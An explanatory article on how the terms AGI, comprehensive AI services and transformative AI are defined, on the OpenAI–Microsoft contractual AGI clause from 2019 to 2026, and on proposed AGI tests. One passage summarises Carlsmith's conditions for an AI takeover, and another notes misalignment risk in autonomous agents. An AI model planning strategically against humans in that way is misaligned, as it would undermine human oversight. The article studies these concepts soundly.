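# AGI, comprehensive AI services and transformative AI: what the terms mean and how AI safety strategy uses them

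## What the three terms describe and where they came from

People who write about AI safety have no agreed name for the advanced AI that concerns them, but three terms recur in their work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model that the engineer Eric Drexler published in 2019, in which general capability comes from many task-focused AI services rather than from one agent. Some of these services develop new ones. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that causes a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution.

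Each term answers a different question. AGI describes what a system can do. CAIS describes how capability is organised, and could apply even if no single service did more than one job. TAI describes what happens to the world, and leaves open what sort of system makes it happen. (The word has no connection with the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models.)

A system can be AGI or TAI without being both. If a laboratory built a system that equalled a human professional at every desk job but kept it switched off, the system would be AGI but would not transform society. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, takes the reverse case from Holden Karnofsky, whose definition of TAI is given above. Karnofsky argues that AI able to automate human research and development would be enough for explosive effects on society, even if it fell short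 of AGI. Some systems would be both. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has tried to forecast when TAI will arrive, describes a "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs, as an example of something that would transform society. Such a program would also meet many definitions of AGI.

CAIS is also the abbreviation for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco that has no connection with Drexler's model. It published the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "CAIS" nearly always means the organisation in news stories, but it means the model in arguments over whether advanced AI has to be a single agent.

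### The origin of "AGI"

AGI is the oldest of the three terms. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used it in November 1997 in a paper on nanotechnology and international security for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution*, he was a follower of Drexler, whose field at the time was nanotechnology. In 2019, Drexler argued that general capability need not belong to a single agent.

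METR's *AGI*, a briefing paper from a research group that evaluates AI models, quotes Gubrud's definition. It covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to supply the intelligence. The last condition is about practical use, which suits Gubrud's focus on weapons and security, since military planners care more about whether a machine can take over a person's job than whether it understands itself. The definition does not require the system to have aims of its own.

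Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited a 2007 book titled *Artificial General Intelligence*. The broadcaster TRT World dates the term from that book, which is ten years too late, but its article explains why the editors wanted a name. They said they had to "christen" their subject to set it apart from "run-of-the-mill" AI research, and described it as "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". Most AI researchers were then building programs for particular jobs, and general intelligence was a slightly disreputable goal. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that during the slump in AI research in the 1990s anyone who talked of building real thinking machines seemed "a nutcase". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also remembers being thought eccentric at best.

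Goertzel and Pennachin defined AGI, "loosely speaking", as a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. Unlike Gubrud's definition, theirs does not mention human beings. A machine could therefore meet it while doing worse than people at everything, provided it was versatile and kept learning. That machine would not qualify under Gubrud's definition, though one with no self-understanding might.

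Later definitions have mostly kept Gubrud's comparison with people and dropped self-understanding. METR gives the common definition as a hypothetical system at least as capable as people at almost every cognitive task. For its own purposes, METR chose a stricter definition, under which AGI can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last months. A system that only matched an ordinary person at cognitive tasks would meet the common definition but not METR's own.

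### Superintelligence and agents

"Matches or exceeds" sets a minimum but no maximum. An AI far above that minimum is called a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the word to a wide audience, but the idea is older. Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026) recounts that the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass people in all intellectual activities. Good pointed out that such a machine could design still better machines, and called the possible result an intelligence explosion.

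That possibility is one reason why people conflate AGI and superintelligence. AISafety.info describes superintelligence as by far the most demanding of the terms it compares, but adds that AI might meet it only a short time after the others. If so, a planner may see little point in separate terms. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" and always expected machines to pass it. But generality and capability are separate properties. Musser illustrates this with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in Musser's article that many people who now say AGI mean what he would call superintelligence.

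The US government has recently added another source of confusion. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026), defines the new term in its third section as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, at least until the president or Congress adopts another definition. Federal agencies can therefore call ordinary software "Super Intelligence" even when it is nowhere near superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Nautilus cites, compared the change to renaming biology "eternal life technologies". Trump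 has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, will make the term mandatory. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face free-speech challenges, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

The other basic word, *agent*, means an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps. A program told to raise a shop's profits, and left to decide what to stock and whom to write to, is an agent. A program that translates a page and then stops is a service, because it delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. In the debate over CAIS, *agent* usually has a narrower meaning, a system with open-ended, long-term goals.

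Agency varies separately from generality. A chess program chooses its own moves towards a goal but can do nothing else, and one could at least imagine a system that answers questions on any subject but never acts on its own. The difference matters for safety because some of the best-known arguments about danger depend on agency. According to AISafety.info's summary, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith traces the risk of an AI takeover to systems that combine three properties: they are more powerful than people at important tasks, they plan towards goals using a model of the world, and they understand their strategic situation with respect to humans. A definition of AGI that mentions only performance guarantees at most the first of these. Some definitions also include a degree of agency. Goertzel and Pennachin's includes "autonomous self-control", and OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly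 autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Drexler's model allows for agents too, but only as one class of product among the services.

### Sorting the definitions

In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), Matthijs Maas gathered 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. He starts by asking what people want a definition for, and does not try to find the correct one. Researchers who want to *build* advanced AI need to agree on their field's boundaries and long-range goals. People who *study* it from outside, such as economists or political scientists, need terms that help them trace its effects on society. People who want to *regulate* it need terms that legislators can write into law and courts can apply, and a badly chosen term can defeat a law's purpose.

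The definitions themselves fall into four kinds, according to the feature of advanced AI that they pick out.

| Kind of definition | What it picks out | Some of the terms | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The design of the system, or the sort of intelligence it has | AGI in most definitions, CAIS, superintelligence, foundation model | Ambiguous and hard to measure |
| Development path | The method that leads to the system | Whole-brain emulation (a software copy of a brain), frontier model defined by computation | Goes out of date when methods change |
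| Societal change | The size of the effect on society | TAI, AGI in its economic definition, general-purpose technology | Often clear only in retrospect |
| Critical capability | A particular ability with very large consequences | High-level machine intelligence, frontier model defined by what it can do | Nobody can list every such ability in advance |

Definitions based on form or development path tend to suit builders, while those based on societal change or critical capability tend to suit people who study effects. A regulator could use any of the four kinds, but Maas thinks that impacts and capabilities usually serve better in practice. AI can cause harm before any single system is fully general, and a government that watches only for "real AGI" may find that it always seems about to arrive. Maas also defends using the term AGI in public debate, even for people who doubt that anyone will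 build it soon. Several leading companies say that AGI is their goal, and the public can hardly hold them to account for that goal without discussing it.

AGI and CAIS both fall under form. This is about right, even though people often present them as rivals. Drexler, in wording that Maas reproduces, calls the services a model of "flexible, general intelligence". Both terms concern general intelligence, but they differ on how it will be organised. The category is coarser than the questions at the start of this section, because it combines what a system can do with how that capability is organised. It also includes superintelligence, one level above AGI. A variant that also requires "revolutionary technological and economic advances" appears again under societal change.

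Maas lists about twenty definitions of AGI based on task performance, six of TAI and one of CAIS, as one would expect given that AGI is a slogan, TAI a term of art and CAIS a single author's model. The six definitions of TAI do not agree very well. One requires a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy. Another requires only practically irreversible change that is broad enough to affect most important aspects of life, with a companion term, "radically transformative AI", for change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A third describes AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, and does not mention society. TAI's main definitions place it under societal change, but an author who writes "transformative" may not be using Karnofsky's threshold.

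Maas sorts definitions rather than terms, so the same term can appear in two categories. AGI is the most important case. Maas places OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work, under societal change, beside TAI. That placement is open to doubt, because Maas puts a similar definition under critical capability. It defines high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions require only that AI could outcompete human workers, not that any employer has tried using it in their place.

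Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, offers a purer example of AGI as societal change. METR reports his benchmark as 10 per cent growth in world GDP. A system could satisfy OpenAI's wording on the day its training ended, but it could meet Nadella's benchmark only after businesses had used it on an enormous scale and economists had measured the resulting growth.

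## AGI as a contract term: OpenAI and Microsoft, 2018 to 2026

Nadella had a commercial reason to care how AGI was defined. Under the companies' 2019 deal, Microsoft's rights to new OpenAI technology would end at AGI, so a distant benchmark such as 10 per cent growth in world GDP would have protected Microsoft for a long time. OpenAI's own definition was vaguer and could have been met much sooner. In 2023 the companies reportedly changed the terms that depended on that definition. They changed the terms in 2025 and appear to have dropped them in April 2026.

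### The words of the charter

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

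Loose wording does little harm in a mission statement because nobody's income depends on it, but the parties to a contract could dispute almost every word of this definition.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear what to count. For example, an imaginary town has ten workers in three occupations. Each occupation consists of ten different tasks, which take equal amounts of time, and an AI system does some of them better than the workers do.

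| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Tasks the AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 2 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Electrician | 4 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 1 of 10 |
| Care worker | 4 | $25,000 | $100,000 | 1 of 10 |

The AI outperforms people at 12 of the 30 tasks, or 40 per cent. It could take over only the two lawyers' jobs entirely, which is 20 per cent of the jobs. The work it does better than people accounts for $330,000 of the $600,000 paid in wages, or 55 per cent (all of the lawyers' pay and a tenth of everyone else's). The system is therefore AGI only when measured by wages, and falls well short on the other two measures.

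None of these counts is stable either. Somebody has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. If a consultant divided the lawyers' work into thirty tasks instead of ten, the AI would win at 32 out of 50, or 64 per cent, without having improved. Changes in wages also affect the result. If competition from the AI cut each lawyer's pay to $50,000, the work at which it outperforms people would be worth $130,000 out of $400,000, less than a third, and the system would no longer qualify. A contract could avoid this by using wages from a fixed base year, but the charter does not name one.

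The charter's phrase "economically valuable" leaves it unclear whether valuable but unpaid work counts, such as looking after one's own children. The phrase also seems to include manual work, so whether a system meets the charter's definition might depend on progress in robotics. METR's definition covers only non-physical work, so software alone could meet it.

"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost, and the humans in the comparison could be average workers or the best in their field. A system might also beat people on a test but do badly in an office, where instructions are incomplete and colleagues change their minds. "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that only helps a person work faster. However, human professionals also have supervisors, and the phrase does not specify how long a system must manage without one.

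### The 2019 deal

By 2019 OpenAI needed far more money for computing than donors were giving it. It created a for-profit arm, which it called a "capped-profit" company, that limited investors' returns and would pass everything above the cap to the non-profit. On 22 July it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them, because building a product, the obvious way to cover costs, would have changed its focus.

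The deal excluded AGI itself. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Kahn (2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*) that the licences existed to pay for building AGI and that OpenAI could refuse any of them. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It would not disclose Microsoft's cap, but expected AGI to be worth many times any such limit. Sam Altman, its chief executive, explained the reasoning for such caps in 2020, saying that a successful AGI project might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe" and that no one group of investors should have that (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*).

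Brockman's announcement also described AGI differently from the charter, as a system that would master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person could, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". A system that did most ordinary jobs slightly better than ordinary workers would meet the charter's definition but not Brockman's description. A brilliant scientific adviser that never acted on its own might fit only Brockman's.

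The contract's definition of AGI apparently followed the charter's. The contract's text stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early donor, had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to a short news item, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement uses the charter's words but in the singular, defining AGI as "a highly autonomous system". The charter's plural would fairly easily cover a large collection of separate AI services that together did most of the world's work, each better than people at one kind of task. Under the contract's singular, OpenAI would have had to argue that the whole collection was one system. The jury rejected Musk's suit as too late, so the trial produced no ruling on such questions.

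OpenAI eventually disclosed on its website that the six directors of its non-profit would decide whether it had attained AGI. Once they decided that it had, the system would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to the page on OpenAI's structure, which VentureBeat quoted in November 2023. Microsoft had at most a right to be consulted, which the commentator Siegler mentions in passing.

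Microsoft could only lose from a declaration of AGI. It would keep its licences to older technology but get nothing new. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, confirms that the first agreements gave Microsoft no interest in anything after AGI. The directors' position was more mixed. Their legal duty was to the mission, and Suzy Fulton, a lawyer interviewed by VentureBeat, noted that OpenAI wanted most of them to hold no equity. But the company they controlled would have gained a great deal, since it could have sold its best system on its own terms. Fortune (2024) wrote that everything would change "to OpenAI's advantage". However, if Microsoft had thought the declaration dishonest, OpenAI could have lost its main source of money and computing.

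Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that leaving such a question to a board was unusual but that he saw no legal obstacle to it. He thought a "big dispute" was possible, because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the non-profit's mission.

### The reported profit test

In December 2024, the technology news outlet The Information reported on a test for AGI that would have protected Microsoft. Its account, quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, was based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The documents put that total at about $100 billion. Neither company announced the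 test, so the evidence for it is The Information's reporting.

The Information's phrase "only when" makes the profits necessary for AGI but not sufficient, so a company that earned $100 billion from advertising would not thereby have built AGI. Many retellings nonetheless turned the sum into the definition itself, as in Slashdot's headline *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* fits The Information's wording better, because it describes the sum as an addition to a definition much like the charter's.

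The profit test can be understood as protection for an investor. Under the charter's wording alone, the board could have declared AGI before Microsoft had earned its return. With the profit test added, OpenAI could not reach AGI under the contract until it had systems capable of earning enough to pay the early investors in full. The board would have kept its formal power to declare AGI but lost most of its freedom to do so early. OpenAI was losing money and, The Decoder reported, did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

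The reported test was still open to dispute because it concerns an *ability* to generate profits, which a company can claim years before the money comes in. This may explain why Microsoft still feared a premature declaration of AGI, as Windows Central reported during the companies' 2025 renegotiation. Microsoft could have challenged such a declaration in court as an act of bad faith.

Evidence from Musk's trial makes a sum of this size plausible. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that figure from Microsoft's planning documents of early 2023, and GeekWire reports that it appeared in a memo to Microsoft's board about a total investment of $13 billion. California Insider reports that the target would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until Microsoft had received it. Four such increases would turn $92 billion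 into about $191 billion. If the AGI test used the same target, which the trial coverage does not establish, the threshold for AGI would have roughly doubled in four years for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced a new agreement with Microsoft and its own conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration, according to OpenAI (2025). The table shows what depended on AGI under this agreement and what the companies announced about each item six months later. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service, and an API lets other companies' software use a model.

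| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's IP rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
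| Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API | Until AGI | Ended |
| Computing thresholds for models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's IP in pursuit of AGI | Before a declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |

The most valuable item, the licence to models and products, no longer depended on AGI. Microsoft also held about 27 per cent of the new corporation, a stake that OpenAI valued at roughly $135 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every shareholder now had ordinary stock with no special cap. A declaration would still have cost Microsoft its share of revenue, but as a shareholder it would have recovered part of the loss. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts that share at 20 per cent. OpenAI would have kept that revenue and gained the freedom to sell through other clouds, though it had agreed to spread the payments over a longer period.

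Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the old contract had ruled out until 2030, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reported that the panel would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which overstates the panel's role. According to OpenAI, the panel could reject a declaration of AGI but could not start the process. This protected Microsoft against a false claim, but the announcement did not cover the case in which OpenAI had built AGI and chose not to declare it. OpenAI might have had reasons not to, since a declaration would have brought political attention as well as money.

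OpenAI did not name the panel's members or publish the criteria they would use. Siegler thought the panel was better than leaving the decision to OpenAI's board, which had "a huge conflict of interest". But he wondered how experts could judge AGI when nobody, including the two companies, could define it.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said their existing terms still stood, including the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, but they did not disclose the definition. It is especially unclear what happened to the profit test. The reported version referred to the maximum profits of early investors, and the switch to ordinary stock had removed that maximum. The companies had either fixed a sum in advance, rewritten the test by October,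 or returned to something like the charter's wording.

### The amendment of April 2026

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies announced another agreement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. The announcement, which Microsoft published in the same words, does not mention AGI or the panel.

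Most people concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force. Willison, a software developer who had traced its wording over the years, qualified this with "as far as I can tell", and Ars Technica called the phrase about technology progress an "apparent reference" to the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the end of the clause as fact. So does Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), from Brazil, which adds that there is no longer a panel or any duty to announce AGI.

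The inference is very strong for the payments, which now have an end date and a cap whatever OpenAI builds, and strong for the licence, which has a fixed end, and the two kinds of exclusivity, which no longer exist. It is weaker for the research methods and the computing thresholds. Both depended on AGI in October 2025, and the companies announced no change to either, so a panel could in principle still be needed. OpenAI's share prospectus may settle this. The company filed a confidential draft in May 2026 but does not plan to list its shares before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

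The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the immediate cause of the clause's end was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach the existing contract. Once the companies had agreed to end exclusivity, an AGI clause mattered much less, so doubts about the definition may not have been what ended it.

### A contested concept as a trigger

The clause's vagueness was useful in 2019 because it let OpenAI and Microsoft sign without agreeing on where sellable technology ended and AGI began. OpenAI wanted to keep AGI for humanity, and Microsoft wanted technology it could sell soon. Most of the problems with the vagueness came later, and they grew as the models improved and Microsoft's investment rose from $1 billion to $13 billion.

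Courts can apply vague contract terms such as "reasonable" because they have centuries of cases to draw on. AGI had no such history, and the party with the power to declare it also stood to profit from doing so. The profit test and the panel each dealt with part of this problem. A sum of money is easier to check than a comparison with all human workers, but profit also depends on prices, costs and competitors, so a company that built AGI and sold it cheaply might never have passed. The panel had no stake in the result, but apparently it still had no public standard to judge by.

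The contract term also required an identifiable moment when AGI was reached, and OpenAI had come to doubt that there would be one. The Decoder reports that by March 2025 the company no longer expected a sudden transformation and saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. Nadella had already dismissed a company's declaring that it had reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Both chief executives then accepted an agreement in which a revenue share still depended on AGI. Nadella's scepticism was at least consistent with Microsoft's interests, though, since Microsoft lost nothing as long as nobody declared AGI.

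Dates and caps avoid the problem of interpreting "AGI", but they also give up the original clause's protection, which was meant to keep AGI out of the hands of one group of investors. If OpenAI built AGI in 2028, by any definition, Microsoft would have no right to it under the 2019 terms but could use it through 2032 under the current ones, as far as the companies have described them. When public claims that AGI had arrived appeared in September 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue whether or not the claims were true.

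## Scales and tests for AGI, and the claims of September 2026

Checking the claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived required a test, and researchers had proposed several. The two most fully developed start from the usual comparison with people and try to specify what it leaves open, such as which people to compare a system with and how many tasks the system may fail.

### Levels of AGI

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed replacing the single threshold with a scale. They modelled it on the standard levels of driving automation, which let engineers and regulators discuss partly self-driving cars without arguing over what counts as a driverless one. The scale's two dimensions are performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given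 performance.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators | None |
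| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Level 0 is for software without AI, such as a calculator. Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", but the team later adopted the name used in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan.

From the second level up, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. To count as Competent, a program that translates Finnish into English would have to match an average translator. Doing better than nine in ten people picked at random would show little about its skill, because most people know no Finnish.

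A general system reaches a level by meeting that standard on "most" non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its level therefore depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose a system took a test of ten tasks and ranked at the 99th percentile on three, the 90th on two, the 60th on two, the 30th on two and the 5th on one. It would be an Expert AGI if "most" meant half the tasks, Competent if it meant seven in ten, and Emerging if it meant nine in ten. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people are also bad at some things, and they decline to set a figure. They also did not build a test, because they thought the choice of tasks was too complex for one team and wanted other organisations and disciplines to take part.

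Even without a test, the scale helps clarify what people mean by AGI. Morris and colleagues place several earlier definitions on it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI, which is correct if AGI starts at Emerging. The definition Shane Legg popularised, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, belongs at Competent. The OpenAI charter's definition fits best at Exceptional. People using these definitions could therefore agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

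The framework rates a system by what it *can* do, whether or not anyone deploys it. How the system does it doesn't matter, so consciousness and humanlike thinking are irrelevant. Morris and colleagues admit that users may get worse results than a system is capable of producing. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought most people got only Competent results from it, because writing good instructions for it was hard.

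Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users choose among them, so a laboratory could build an Expert AGI and use it only as a tool. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous systems" would not cover a system used this way. Separating ability from autonomy is useful for safety because the risk depends on both. Morris and colleagues list misalignment as a risk of fully autonomous agents, and expect most of the extreme dangers to appear at the Exceptional level of ability and above.

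Critics have mostly criticized how the framework treats generality, which has only two levels while performance has five. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel credit the framework with making discussion more nuanced. But according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to classify agents, they object to treating a system as either narrow or general and propose five degrees of breadth instead. The objection seems right, because a system that could do everything an accountant or a lawyer does, and nothing else, has no obvious place in the table.

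*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) audits several families of definition as standards for judging claims about AGI. It rates Levels of AGI highly for making generality explicit and for stating exactly what part autonomy plays. It rates the framework lower on resistance to moving goalposts, because Google DeepMind wrote it and no fixed procedure governs who would choose the benchmarks or revise the levels. If a rival company claimed to have built AGI, Google DeepMind would help score the claim.

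### The well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) kept the single threshold and tried to make it measurable. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its cognitive abilities. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, and the paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophic risks from AI, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models.

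To find out what such an adult can do, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists built this theory by giving people many tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at one kind of puzzle tend to be good at another, the two probably draw on a common ability. The theory sorts these abilities into broad ones and narrower ones beneath them, and many commercial intelligence tests follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains worth ten points each, and scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

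| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
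| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The memory storage domain covers what a system learns after training, so the zeros do not mean that the models had forgotten what they were trained on. A tester might mention a grocery list one day and ask for it the next.

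A total of this kind lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would average 90 per cent, which seems close to AGI, even though Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would suffer from a form of amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but a simple average does not reflect that limit.

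A geometric mean comes closer. It multiplies the ten scores, as fractions of full marks, and takes the tenth root. One zero makes the product zero, so the same system gets 0 per cent. But the geometric mean is too sensitive near zero. If the system scored 1 per cent on memory instead of zero, its overall score would rise from 0 to 63 per cent, and if it scored 10 per cent on memory, its overall score would be 79 per cent. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, so the geometric mean would not show the large improvement between them.

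The choice of average does not affect which systems count as AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold at 100 per cent and both averages reach 100 only when every domain does. It does affect how close a system seems to be, so they recommend publishing all ten scores and treating the total as a convenience, though people naturally quote the totals.

The threshold is also stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Calculus is worth two points, so a successful lawyer who has forgotten it could score at most 98 per cent and would not qualify. The paper acknowledges that full marks require high proficiency in everything tested, which goes well beyond having a degree. It also acknowledges that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and that its examples are in English and culturally specific.

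Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and leave evaluators to grade models on them by hand, using the best tests available. This keeps a company from simply training its model on a fixed set of questions, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

A harder dispute is over what counts as having an ability. Developers compensate for a model's missing memory by giving it a huge amount of text to read at once, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", and think they create an illusion of generality and fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated experience. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disagrees in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He cares about whether a system can learn from a user and adapt, and treats where it stores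 its memories as a detail. He says that letting models write notes in a scratchpad has worked far better than anyone had reason to expect.

If only capabilities matter, as Morris and colleagues hold, Brockman has the stronger argument. A system that reads yesterday's grocery list from its notes has remembered the list for any purpose the user cares about. Hendrycks and colleagues may still turn out to be right about learning a job over several months, since whether notes are enough for that is an empirical question.

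Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework that specifies the human side of the comparison in more detail. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who include Morris and Legg, argue that existing benchmarks, including those of Hendrycks and the researcher François Chollet, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The first criticism is only partly fair to Hendrycks and colleagues, who spread social abilities across several domains instead of giving them their own. The second is more serious, because the score Hendrycks and colleagues use measures mastery of a list of tasks regardless of how many educated adults could manage the same list.

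Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and machines identical tasks under identical conditions. The people would be a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, a lower bar than Levels of AGI sets by comparing systems with skilled adults. For each of ten mental faculties, evaluators would report what share of the sample the system beat, without combining the results into an overall score. The tasks would be secret, and an independent body would audit the tasks and the results. Much of this does not exist yet. Good tests are scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), and the profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems.

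### Chollet's definition

These frameworks include learning among the things they test, but Chollet defines intelligence by learning alone. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough practice and data. The paper defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If one program reaches a certain standard at chess after 200 games and another reaches it after 20 million, they score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

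ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet co-founded to test for this, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, holds a similar view. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. In the same article, Agüera y Arcas takes nearly the opposite view, that models became general by reading enormous amounts of text. He argues that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system which has mastered language can be asked to do an open-ended range of things, and that "we got AGI when we started to have language".

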